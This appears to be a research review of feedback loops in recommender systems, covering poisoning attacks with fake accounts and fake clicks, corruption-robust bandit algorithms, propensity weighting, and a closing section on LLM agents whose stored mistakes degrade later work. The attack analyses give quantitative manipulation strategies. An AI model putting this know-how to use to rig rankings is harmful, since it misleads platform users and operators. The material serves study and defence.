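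To measure how similar users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender. They then calculated each pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. Two users who have each chosen 50 items, ten of them in common, score $10/90 \approx 0.11$. They compared the results with those for the same users under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items.

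After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one and kept rising, without a corresponding benefit to users. Overlap generally increased most among the users who benefited least. The choice of algorithm also affected which items became popular. Matrix factorisation and a recommender that matches item descriptions to users made people's choices about equally similar, but matrix factorisation concentrated those choices on fewer items.

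The contrast between the schedules suggests that repeated training, and not just a biased first model, produces the lasting effect. But the effect may fade after a single training partly because users run out of good recommendations, since the model recommends only items that existed when it was trained and users can't choose any of them twice. *T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for simulating recommenders, includes a version of this simulation with both schedules, so other researchers can more easily vary such assumptions.

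Mansoury and colleagues used MovieLens 1M, which contains about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people, and ran 20 rounds with each of three recommenders. In every round, they trained the recommender on 80% of the ratings, produced a list for each user, simulated a choice that favoured films near the top, and added the chosen films to the data with estimated ratings. Over the rounds, the average popularity of the recommended films rose for all three recommenders, while the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list fell. Both trends were strongest for Bayesian personalised ranking, a method that learns to rank films a person has chosen above films they have not. The charts show the direction of the changes clearly, but Mansoury and colleagues do not give numbers for their size or explain why the algorithms differed.

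They also give a short calculation that makes the role of timing visible. Let $\bar P_t$ be the average popularity of the items in the log at round $t$, and let the recommended items be more popular than that by $g_t$. If users add $K$ interactions with recommended items to a log of size $|D_t|$, the new average is

$$\bar P_{t+1} = \bar P_t + \frac{K g_t}{|D_t| + K}.$$

If each of the 6,040 MovieLens users adds one film, the new entries make up about 0.6% of the log, so one round moves the average by 0.6% of the gap. Twenty rounds would move it by about 11% of the gap if the gap stayed the same. On a young service with only 10,000 ratings, the same number of additions would move the average by 38% of the gap in a single round. The calculation assumes that recommended items are always more popular than the log's average. It shows how a preference for popular items feeds back into the data,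 but not that every recommender has that preference.

In this simulation, users choose only from their recommendation lists. In the 2026 model by Barlacchi and colleagues, users also choose items they know from elsewhere, so the log includes some evidence that the recommender did not select. Simulations that omit such choices probably overstate how completely a recommender can exclude evidence that would correct it.

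Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study a different possibility, that exposure changes what a person likes. They simulate one user whose interest in an item, $\mu$, can be positive or negative. The chance of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, which is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at 1. For a typical item, a click raises the interest slightly and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount, though for some items the effect is reversed. With the largest step in the simulation, 0.01, interest in a typical item that starts at 1 grows at first by about 0.0046 on average each time the system shows the item. It takes roughly 160 showings to reach 2, where the chance of a click is 88%. Interest that starts at −1 tends to fall by the same amount.

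Jiang and colleagues ran this simulation for 5,000 steps with 100 items, five of them shown at a time. All the recommenders except the random one soon showed only the five items in which the user's interest grew fastest, and the user's interests narrowed too. Even random recommendations pushed interests towards extremes, though much more slowly. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the system keeps showing an item, and the average change pushes the user's interest in it further from zero once it is far enough from zero, that interest eventually grows without limit. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* later identified forms of random variation that prevent such growth, so the result depends on how people's interests behave, which neither simulation measures.

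If customers' preferences are stable, as Chaney and colleagues assume, the shop can still learn what they think of other lamps by showing them those lamps. If seeing the manipulated lamp creates a preference for it, customers may keep choosing it even when the shop offers better ones, and their clicks will accurately reflect what they now want.

### How people respond to an early signal

In a simulation, the researcher decides how strongly people react to rank and popularity. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how real people react in an experiment known as the Music Lab. They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. *Transient dynamics in trial-offer markets with social influence* describes the two conditions. Some participants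 saw the songs in random order, with no information about other people's choices. The rest were divided among eight "worlds" and saw how many times each song had been downloaded in their own world, with the most downloaded songs in the most visible places.

Every world had the same songs, so differences between worlds show how much early chance mattered, as differences between repeated runs of an urn model would. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. According to Salganik and colleagues, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other outcome was possible. An early lead may therefore help items of middling quality most, because their quality alone doesn't decide whether they succeed.

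Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and separated deciding to listen to a song from deciding to download it. In their model, other people's choices affect which songs someone listens to, partly through each song's place on the page, but not whether the listener then downloads them. Following a crowd can be sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of choosing a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city, where the other diners may know something that a visitor does not.

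How easily a recommender can be manipulated therefore depends partly on the signal it learns from. A system that learns from plays or clicks would count the extra listeners as evidence of quality, even if they disliked the song. A system that learns from the share of listeners who download a song would be harder to manipulate. A false signal could raise a poor song's total downloads by bringing it more listeners, but it would not raise that share.

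In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) added false information to the Music Lab, which originally had none. They inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. With 12,207 participants, they found that the false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the inversion did not sustain itself for the market as a whole. The intervention was also much larger than a typical attack, since it reversed the entire ranking, while a seller usually promotes only one or a few products.

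*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments on a news-sharing website to start with one false up-vote, one false down-vote or no false vote. Comments with a false up-vote were more likely to receive further up-votes than comments with no false vote. Comments with a false down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also enough additional up-votes to cancel them. Their net result was slightly better than that of comments with no false vote, though the difference was not statistically significant. Muchnik and colleagues attribute this to the false votes leading more people to vote, combined with people's general preference for voting up.

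That correction required people to see the unfairly rated comments, and the extra votes show that they did. In a recommender, a falsely low rating can push a product off the list, so few customers will see it and object. False criticism might last longer in a recommender than it did on the website, although the experiment does not test this. False praise puts an item in front of more people who could correct it. Whether they do depends on whether they notice a problem and whether the system learns from their disappointment.

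### How researchers measure poisoning attacks

Research on attacks mostly begins and ends at the other end of the path, with the fake accounts and the first model trained on them. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, define the operator's part of the problem as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{rec}\big(f(D, D_M)\big),$$

where $D$ is the genuine data, $D_M$ the malicious data, and $\Theta^*$ the parameters that make the recommender $f$ fit both sets best. The adversary chooses $D_M$ so that this trained model serves the adversary's goal. The definition includes no users who respond to the new recommendations and no later training on their responses.

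*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual measures of success for an attack that promotes an item. The hit ratio is the share of users whose top-k list includes the target item. Other measures record how many places the item rises, how much its predicted rating increases, or how near the top of the list it appears. All compare the system before and after the attack.

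*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports effects from an unusually small number of fake accounts. Mao, Wang and colleagues note that earlier attacks typically needed accounts equal to more than 1% of a platform's users, or more than 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. They tested ratios of 0.1% and 0.05%. Their fake accounts interact with both the target item and a second item that the intended audience is more willing to accept, so the recommender learns to associate the two.

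Mao and colleagues used public data from Amazon's books and arts categories, the games platform Steam, and MovieLens. They used half of each dataset to prepare the fake accounts, then trained the recommenders on the whole dataset plus the fakes. This tests whether the attack still works when the system has genuine data the adversary did not see. They measured how many intended users received the target item among their top 20 recommendations. The results below are for WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation.

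| Dataset | Fake accounts at 0.05% | Hit ratio without and with attack | Fake accounts at 0.1% | Hit ratio without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 5 | 0% → 0.38% | 10 | 0% → 1.14% |
| Amazon Arts | 4 | 0.013% → 0.029% | 9 | 0.011% → 0.73% |
| Steam | 7 | 0% → 0.83% | 15 | 0% → 0.83% |
| MovieLens 1M | 1 | 5.82% → 6.20% | 3 | 5.36% → 6.51% |

These effects are large relative to the number of fake accounts, but few customers see any difference. For the books in the table, the attack was aimed at one of ten groups of readers with similar histories. The published percentages are consistent with a group of about 1,050 people. In a group that size, five fake accounts would put the book in front of four readers, and ten would put it in front of twelve. In a further test on the books data, the target book's average position after the attack was still around 20,300 out of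 20,679, so it stayed near the bottom of the ranking for nearly everyone.

The results at 0.05% are also less certain than those at 0.1%. The MovieLens result depends on a single fake account, and its effect, about 0.4 percentage points, is smaller than the difference between the two baselines without an attack. When the intended audience for the books was a random third of all users, the hit ratio at 0.05% was 0.012%. Another test with the same data, recommender and random choice of audience, also at 0.05%, gave a hit ratio of 0.19%, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An older attack reached 0.15% in that test, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the two attacks are hard to tell apart at 0.05%. At 0.1% the difference was clear, with 0.74% against 0.31%.

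Mao and colleagues also compared target books of different popularity, which bears on the claim that items with little data are easiest to move. At a ratio of 0.1%, books in the most popular quarter gained 0.17 to 0.47 percentage points in hit ratio, depending on the recommender and the group, while the other books gained only 0.05 to 0.15 points. The hit ratio counts only appearances in a user's top 20, so the less popular books may have moved further, for example from position 15,000 to 500, without affecting it. For an attack on an established catalogue, a moderately popular item looks like a better target than an unknown one. The experiment does not cover a new category in which every item has little data.

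The datasets come from platforms where recommendations had already influenced users. Chaney and colleagues warn that such data favour recommenders similar to the one that helped produce them. For example, they expect collaborative filtering to perform well on MovieLens because the MovieLens website uses it. A test "without attack" therefore starts from data that earlier feedback has shaped. Mao and colleagues caution that they did not test their method against a commercial platform's fraud checks, so the results show what fake data can do after a system has accepted them.

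### What a single retraining leaves out

*IndirectAD* measures the hit ratio only for the first poisoned model. To follow the loop, researchers would have to let users respond to that model and then train again, because the same first-round hit ratio can lead to very different results. Suppose ten fake accounts put a book on the lists of twelve readers, giving a hit ratio of 1.14%. One reader in ten buys it, which makes 1.2 genuine purchases on average, and exposure stays in proportion to purchases. If the shop keeps its whole log, there are now 11.2 purchases of the book, and the total grows by 12% a round to about 18 after five rounds. If the shop trains only on the latest round, the ten fake purchases drop out, the 1.2 genuine ones lead to about 0.14 in the next round, and the book soon disappears from the lists.

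As in the Pólya urn, a total can grow without its share growing. A multi-round test therefore needs a second series of runs without the fake accounts, so researchers can see whether the difference in exposure between the two widens or narrows. They could also delete the fake accounts after a few rounds, as a shop might after discovering them. If the book kept its extra exposure, the genuine purchases would be sustaining it.

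Wang, Yu and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on attacks and concluded in 2024 that research focused mainly on immediate effects. They call for studies that follow the effects over longer periods, and suggest that poisoned data may lose influence as a system collects more data and updates its model. This is plausible, particularly for an item that real customers ignore. But when customers see the item because of the attack, the data they add are also influenced by it.

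*IndirectAD* tests an attack without repeated rounds, and the simulations by Chaney and colleagues and by Mansoury and colleagues run repeated rounds without an adversary, so together they don't establish that feedback would amplify a promoted item. Popularity feedback could work against an item that reaches only a dozen lists, since the popular books on everyone else's lists gain purchases faster. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, training the recommenders once and training them repeatedly led to opposite conclusions about whether an effect would last, even though the users and the recommenders were the same.

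## Can exploration and reweighted data correct an early manipulation?

The desk lamp kept its place after the shop deleted the fake accounts because the shop was learning mainly about the lamps it already showed. An operator can learn about other items through exploration, which means sometimes showing items that do not currently look best. The operator can also reweight the data so that clicks on rarely shown items count for more. Reweighting depends on exploration, since an item that nobody sees has no clicks to reweight.

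### Two lamps and two kinds of fake data

The standard model of exploration is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. An algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average payoffs it has to learn. After each choice, it observes only the payoff of the chosen arm.

Suppose a shop shows each visitor one of two lamps. Visitors click on lamp A 10% of the time and on lamp B 8% of the time. The shop's records are accurate so far, with 10 clicks in 100 showings for A and 8 in 100 for B. The seller of B then adds 20 fake showings, all with clicks, which lifts B's record to 28 in 120, or 23%. The shop always shows the lamp with the higher recorded rate, so it now shows only B. After $n$ honest showings, B's recorded rate is on average

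$$\frac{28 + 0.08n}{120 + n},$$

which falls to 10% at $n = 800$. The shop then goes back to A, having lost about 16 clicks compared with showing A throughout. Luck can easily move the date of the return by several hundred showings.

Now suppose the seller's bots leave B alone and view A 40 times without clicking. A's record drops from 10 clicks in 100 showings to 10 in 140, about 7.1%. B has a rate of 8%, this time from 800 clicks in 10,000 showings. The shop again shows only B, but B's rate stays near 8% because that is its true rate. A's record can't change while nobody sees A, so A never appears again. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe this kind of click fraud in online advertising, where a bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger an ad but never clicks it, which benefits a competitor's ad.

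Fake clicks on B cause the shop to show B, and real visitors then reveal that B is worse than its record. But fake non-clicks on A stop the shop from showing A, so real visitors have no chance to correct its record. The shop is more likely to return to A by accident if B's record is short. If B had only 8 clicks in 100 showings, its rate would fall below A's if none of the next 13 visitors clicked, which would happen about a third of the time. The shop would then show A again.

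The correction in the first case disappears if the system ranks by click counts, because an honest showing can add a click but never remove one. B has 28 clicks and A has 10. After 800 showings, B has about 92 clicks and its lead has grown from 18 to about 82, although it is the worse lamp.

### How much exploration is enough?

A simple remedy is to choose a lamp at random for 5% of visitors. In the second case, A then gets half of those visitors, or 2.5% of all showings. It needs $m$ honest showings to get back to 8%, where

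$$\frac{10 + 0.1m}{140 + m} = 0.08,$$

so $m = 60$. At 2.5% of showings, that takes about 2,400 visitors. The method doesn't rescue a shop that ranks by click counts, because B would gain about 78 clicks for every 1,000 visitors and A only 2 or 3.

Exploration continues to lose clicks after A is back in front, because the shop still shows B to 2.5% of visitors. The loss is about 50 clicks per 100,000 visitors. Cutting exploration to 1% reduces the loss to 10 clicks, but A's recovery then takes 12,000 visitors. The number of items matters even more. If 1,000 lamps share the 5%, each is shown to one visitor in 20,000, and it takes 1.2 million visitors to show A 60 times. A large shop would have to concentrate its exploration on plausible candidates, which would leave out a lamp that fake data have pushed down.

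Many bandit algorithms explore less over time, because a fixed rate of exploration keeps losing clicks long after the algorithm has found the best arm. This decline makes recovery from an early attack much slower. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which the chance of exploring at step $t$ was $1/t$. At that rate, A would get its 60 showings only after the total number of visitors had grown by a factor of about $10^{52}$. A slower decline would help, but the theory behind declining exploration is based on early data that have not been manipulated.

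The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) explores in a more targeted way. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the arm with the highest total,

$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average payoff recorded for arm $i$, $N_i$ the number of records behind it, and $\sigma$ a measure of the noise, at most one half for clicks. With $\sigma = 0.5$, lamp A in the second case gets a bonus of 38 percentage points, because it has only 140 records, while B gets less than 5. UCB would therefore show A to the next visitor.

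More fake data can defeat UCB too, because each fake non-click lowers an item's estimated click rate and shrinks its bonus. Suppose fake data have left A with 12,500 records and an estimate of 3%, against B's 8%. UCB then won't show A again until roughly the millionth visitor. With 25,000 such records, it won't show A again until at least the trillionth. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result: the wait grows exponentially with the number of records.

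### When fake data keep arriving

The 5% of random showings corrected the effect of 40 fake non-clicks, but those came in a single batch. If the bots return and keep adding one fake non-click for every four honest showings of A, A's recorded rate settles at 8%, and waiting longer doesn't correct it. A gets 25 honest showings per 1,000 visitors, so this takes about six or seven fake non-clicks per 1,000 visitors.

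Jun and colleagues studied a much stronger attacker who sees every choice and payoff and can alter each payoff before the algorithm receives it. This attacker can make the algorithm choose a poor target arm almost every time, while the total change to the payoffs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In one simulation, a bandit algorithm with declining exploration chose the worse of two arms in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 rounds without an attack. UCB chose the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds.

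The attack takes little manipulation because the attacker alters nothing when the algorithm chooses the target. The attacker only has to lower the payoffs of the other arms, which the algorithm tries less and less often once its data favour the target. Jun and colleagues point out that raising the target's own payoffs would take far more manipulation, because the attacker would have to do it almost every round. The lamps differ in the same way, since B's false record wears off with every honest showing and A's does not. Jun and colleagues' bound on the total manipulation also rises with the total amount of exploration, so if a shop explores at a constant rate, the attacker has to keep altering payoffs.

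Their assumptions favor the attacker. Zeng and colleagues object that nobody can rewrite the ratings of thousands of real customers. A click also can't have a value of minus twenty. Zeng and colleagues instead let the attacker add a limited number of fake records with permitted values. They prove that such an attack can still make UCB choose the target in nearly all rounds, while the fake share of all records shrinks toward zero. They extend the analysis to other algorithms, including ones that explore at random.

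For clicks, however, this guarantee holds only after many records have been collected. The attacker has to push the better items' click rates below the target's with a margin for error, but no click rate can fall below zero. If the target is B, with a click rate of 8%, the looser of the paper's two conditions requires about 7,000 records of B before the attack for the result to hold with 95% probability. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about a shop's first few hundred visitors, though fake data may well work there.

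### Algorithms built for corrupted data

Lykouris and colleagues study the problem from the operator's side, starting with an algorithm called active arm elimination. It shows all items in turn and permanently drops an item once its estimated payoff is clearly below another's. Over $T$ rounds, an adversary can make the algorithm drop the best item by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to $\log T$. The total corruption $C$ is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary makes to any item's payoff in that round. When payoffs are clicks, one fake visit adds at most 1 to $C$.

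If the operator knows $C$, the algorithm can widen the margin of error for an item with $n$ records by $C/n$, the most that the fake data can have moved the item's average. With $C = 40$, the shop would need to show each lamp more than 4,000 times before these added margins were small enough to detect the two-point difference between the lamps.

Lykouris and colleagues handle the usual case, where nobody knows $C$, by running several copies of the algorithm in parallel and sending most visitors to the fastest one. Each slower copy receives about half as many visitors as the one before it. A copy that handles one visitor in 64 receives, on average, less than one of 40 fake visits, so its data are nearly clean. When that copy eventually rejects lamp B, all the faster copies must reject it too.

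*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents BARBAR, an algorithm that never permanently drops an item. It works in periods, each roughly four times as long as the one before. Items that did badly in the last period are shown less often, but always a few times. BARBAR calculates its estimates only from the last period's data, so early fake clicks drop out of the estimates after one period. They still influence which items the algorithm shows next, but in the proof, the bound on this influence shrinks eightfold with each period, faster than the periods grow.

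The guarantees limit the expected loss of payoff compared with always choosing the best item. Later work has mainly changed how that limit depends on $C$. The table shows only the part of the limit due to corruption, without constants or logarithms. In the formulas, $K$ is the number of items and $\Delta$ is the difference in payoff between the best item and the next best. The last column applies each formula to the two lamps, with $C = 40$ and $\Delta = 0.02$. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) modifies BARBAR so that an adversary can no longer influence the length of its periods. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, analyse an algorithm called SAMBA, which after every response slightly adjusts each item's chance of being shown.

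| Source | Loss due to corruption | Two lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | $KC/\Delta$ | 4,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | $KC$ | 80 |
| *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* | $C$ | 40 |
| Liu and colleagues | $C/\Delta$ | 2,000 |

These figures compare formulas and do not predict lost clicks. Liu and colleagues call their result asymptotically optimal, but that ignores the factor $1/\Delta$, which is 50 here. The result also requires a step size below a limit that depends on $\Delta$, which the shop doesn't know. By their argument, once a burst of corruption stops, SAMBA returns to where it was in a number of steps roughly proportional to the size of the burst.

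The formulas leave out constants that can be large. With two lamps, a million visitors and a 5% chance of failure, BARBAR's published settings make its first period about 18,000 visitors long, during which it shows both lamps equally often. The simple 5% rule would have brought A back in 2,400 visitors. The settings needed for BARBAR's proof are probably more cautious than necessary in practice, but the simple rule has no such proven guarantee against a cleverer adversary.

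No algorithm can avoid this trade-off. Lykouris and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's loss grows only logarithmically on honest data, some attacks must cause a loss proportional to $C$. Such an algorithm must rarely try the item that looks worse for long stretches. An adversary who corrupts the data before one of these stretches can make the best item look worse, and the algorithm then gathers too little evidence to detect the error. By contrast, *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) cites a bound that grows only with the square root of $C$. Liu and colleagues explain that such bounds measure loss differently, and that using true payoffs instead adds a term proportional to $C$.

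The guarantees depend on the total amount of corruption, not its timing. After a single early batch of 40 fake visits, $C$ stays at 40 however long the shop runs. If 1% of a million visits are fake, $C$ can reach 10,000, and BARBAR's $KC$ term can reach 20,000. Showing B to all million visitors would also lose 20,000 clicks, so the guarantee no longer rules out that outcome.

An attacker can take over a bandit with total corruption that grows only logarithmically, while a robust algorithm loses only in proportion to $C$. These results are compatible partly because Jun and colleagues attack standard algorithms. They also count only changes to the payoff of the arm the algorithm actually chose, whereas Lykouris and colleagues count the largest change prepared for any arm. If an attacker wants to spoil every showing of a rarely shown item, the total is much smaller under the first measure. In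 *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) design algorithms for an attacker who sees the choice first, but the guarantees are weaker. When the operator doesn't know the attacker's budget, one of their bounds grows with $C^2$.

A shop also shows lamps in lists rather than one at a time. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends robust bandits to a model in which users read down a ranked list, and claims to be the first to do so.

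### Weighting clicks by the chance of being shown

Exploration changes what the shop collects. Inverse propensity weighting changes how it counts what it has collected. The propensity of an item is its chance of being shown, and the method divides each click by that chance. Suppose the shop shows A to 99% of 10,000 visitors and B to 1%. A gets 990 clicks and B gets 8. The weighted totals are

$$\frac{990}{0.99} = 1{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8}{0.01} = 800,$$

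which are the numbers of clicks each lamp would get if the shop showed it to all 10,000 visitors.

The same idea works for training a recommender. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes the usual form, in which training minimises a weighted error,

$$L = \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{j} \frac{e_j}{p_j}.$$

The sum covers the ratings in the log. For each rating $j$, $e_j$ measures how far the model's prediction is from the actual rating, and $p_j$ is the chance that the log contains that rating. $U$ and $I$ are the numbers of users and items. A rating with a 1% chance of appearing counts 100 times when it appears, so on average every rating counts once. According to *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018), a ranking model trained this way on clicks converges to the model that training on true relevance judgements would produce.

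That result requires correct propensities. A shop that picks items at random with fixed probabilities knows them, but most shops have to estimate them. Chen and colleagues describe how an operator can separate the effect of position from the quality of the items by shuffling results at random and comparing click rates at each position. Other methods use an item's popularity as a stand-in for its propensity. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that reweighting is sensitive to errors in the estimated propensities. If the shop estimates them from popularity, fake clicks distort the weights as well as the click totals. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) still builds on reweighting, with a more elaborate model of propensity.

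Weighting also can't help an item with no chance of being shown, because the shop would have to divide by zero. Statisticians call the requirement that every item have some chance of being shown "positivity". In the second attack on the lamps, a shop without exploration violates this requirement, so no weighting of its log can reveal that A is better.

### Correcting the loop over many rounds

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* applies the idea to systems that retrain repeatedly. Its method, CAFL, estimates how users would rate an item if recommendations didn't depend on earlier ratings. In the actual system, earlier ratings affect recommendations only through the current estimate of users' preferences. CAFL therefore divides each rating's weight in training by the chance of recommending the item given that estimate. The operator can calculate this chance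 from the system itself.

Many recommenders never show a user the same item twice, which violates positivity. In these cases, CAFL uses the user's response from another round in which the system could have shown the item. This works only if every user-item pair had some chance of appearing, the user's response to an item doesn't change over time, and recommending an item to one user doesn't affect how others rate it in that round.

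In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82. A simple correction for popularity reached 1.99, which was no clear improvement given the variation between runs. But the simulated loop was mild, because each of the 100 top-ranked items was only ten times as likely to appear as any other item, so nearly half of all recommendations went to items outside the top 100. A shop with a fixed top-ten list has far less evidence to reweight. In another simulation, CAFL made users' recommendations more alike, and so did training on randomly chosen items, which suggests that feedback is not always what makes recommendations similar.

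None of these simulations include fake users. CAFL corrects for which ratings the system collects, but it assumes those ratings are genuine. If 20 fake accounts praise a lamp, CAFL can estimate how the lamp would have done if shown to everyone, but the estimate still includes the fake praise. As data accumulate, the method slowly reduces the inverse-probability part of an early record's weight. In the simplest version, with one recommendation per step, 97% of that part remains after the system has observed 3% of all user-item pairs. Fake accounts that post early ratings and then stop also break the assumption that responses stay the same over time.

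### What a fake click weighs

Inverse propensity weighting makes a fake click more powerful where honest evidence is scarce. In the example with 10,000 visitors, B has a weighted total of 800. Each fake click on B counts 100 times, so three fake clicks raise its total to 1,100, above A's 1,000. If the shop ranked by raw clicks, the seller would need more than 980 fake clicks. Ranking by plain click rate has the same weakness, since the three fake clicks would raise B's rate from 8 in 100 to 11 in 103, also above A's. Any method that removes the advantage of past exposure has to rely on small samples for rarely shown items.

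How much a weight of 100 helps the seller depends on which clicks the shop counts. If it counts only clicks on lamps that it chose to show, a fake visitor has a 1% chance of seeing B, so the seller needs about 100 visits for each fake click, and the weight only offsets those visits. If the shop also counts clicks from people who searched for B by name, and gives them the same weight, each fake visit can count as 100 clicks. An operator can prevent this by logging how each visitor reached the item and applying the weights only to random showings.

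The weights also help the better lamp recover. Suppose the three fake clicks have put B in front, and the shop now shows B to 99% of the next 10,000 visitors and A to 1%. B gets about 792 real clicks, which count as 800 after weighting, and A gets about 10, which count as 1,000. Over both rounds, A leads again by 2,000 to 1,900 on average. But A could easily get seven or thirteen clicks instead of ten, and each click changes its total by 100. A shop with ten times as many visitors could be much more confident of the result.

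An operator can limit such swings by capping the weights, which is called clipping. With a cap of 20, each click on B in the first round counts 20 times, so its eight honest and three fake clicks total 220. B stays well behind A despite the fake clicks.

The cap makes the average incorrect, because it undercounts honest clicks on any item that the shop shows less than 5% of the time. Clipping therefore protects whichever lamp is already in front, even if fake clicks put it there. If the seller uses enough fake clicks to put B in front despite the cap, or did so before the shop introduced it, A becomes the rarely shown lamp. Its ten honest clicks per round now count as 200, against 800 for B, so A appears to have a 2% click rate, and further rounds at the same rates widen B's lead.

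With two lamps, the shop can avoid this by showing each to at least 5% of visitors, so that no weight exceeds 20. A shop with 1,000 lamps and one place on the page can't do that. Even if it chose which lamp to show each visitor entirely at random, each lamp would have a 0.1% chance of being shown, and each click would need a weight of 1,000.

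## How do an agent's own errors come back through its memory?

An agent can fill its memory with false records even without an attacker, because it makes mistakes in ordinary work and stores the results. When a similar task comes up, it may retrieve the mistake as a worked example, repeat it and store it again. Because nobody designed these records to make an agent retrieve or obey them, experiments on them measure the effect of the feedback loop alone.

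### Storing every result

Xiong and colleagues ran three agents through long series of tasks. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code that searches a database. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. The CIC-IoT agent classifies network traffic data into 34 types of attack. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in memory and retrieved between one and four for every task.

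The experiment compared four rules for adding records. Under the first, the memory stayed fixed, and under the second, the agent stored every finished task. The third used a coarse filter: an LLM judged whether each result was good enough to keep. For EHRAgent, this filter was only the LLM's own signal that it had finished the task. The fourth used a strict filter that compared each result with the known correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

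| Rule | EHRAgent (2,392 tasks) | AgentDriver (2,000 tasks) | CIC-IoT agent (1,200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Store everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Coarse filter | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Strict filter | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than if they had learned nothing. The CIC-IoT agent's loss was negligible, at three tasks out of 1,200. It succeeded on only five more tasks with the coarse filter than with the fixed memory, and on 37 more with the strict filter.

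The coarse filter helped EHRAgent even though more than half of the records it added must have been wrong. It added 1,781 records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. AgentDriver's coarse filter was more accurate. It added 981 records in a run with about 740 successes, so as many as three quarters of them may have been good. Yet AgentDriver did worse than with its fixed memory. This may be because it retrieves only one record per task, so a flawed new record takes the place of a correct original. EHRAgent retrieves four, and its original memory was helping it little.

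### Copying and its effects

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. For EHRAgent, they compared questions using text embeddings and answers using software that detects copied code. Where the agents added records, the memory came to hold closer matches for new tasks, and the outputs grew more similar to the retrieved ones.

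That correlation would appear even if the agent never copied anything, because similar questions often have similar correct answers. Two further tests on AgentDriver give better evidence of copying. In one, the agent retrieved the same records as before, but the researchers had replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better, and this advantage grew over time under the store-everything rule and the coarse filter but shrank under the strict filter. In the other test, the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's original records and let it store nothing new. Its success rate fell rapidly within 500 tasks.

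Errors in retrieved records therefore cause errors in new tasks. The gap in the first test may have grown because new errors built on older ones, or because the agent's own flawed records made up a larger part of the memory as it grew. Xiong and colleagues call the process error propagation and describe errors as compounding, but telling these explanations apart would require correcting only the records that earlier errors had influenced.

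Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model. Xiong and colleagues repeated some of the AgentDriver tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found similar trends, but those tests compared the fixed memory only with strict filtering, with and without deletion, so the evidence that storing everything does harm comes from GPT-4o-mini alone.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* provides indirect evidence from newer models. Wang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of tasks, and in all nine combinations, an agent that retrieved records of its past attempts did better than one without memory. The average success rate was 53.5% with memory and 40.6% without. The losses in the table are relative to a fixed memory that already held examples with correct answers, whereas the agent without memory in this study had no examples at all. The two results are compatible because a growing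 memory of mixed quality can be worse than a small, correct one but better than none.

### Deleting bad records

An agent can also store a record and remove it later if it turns out to be harmful. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it about five times or more and the tasks that used it went badly on average. When the strict evaluator judged those tasks, EHRAgent's accuracy rose from 38.89% to 42.65%, and the CIC-IoT agent's from 63.33% to 67.67%. AgentDriver gained less than one point.

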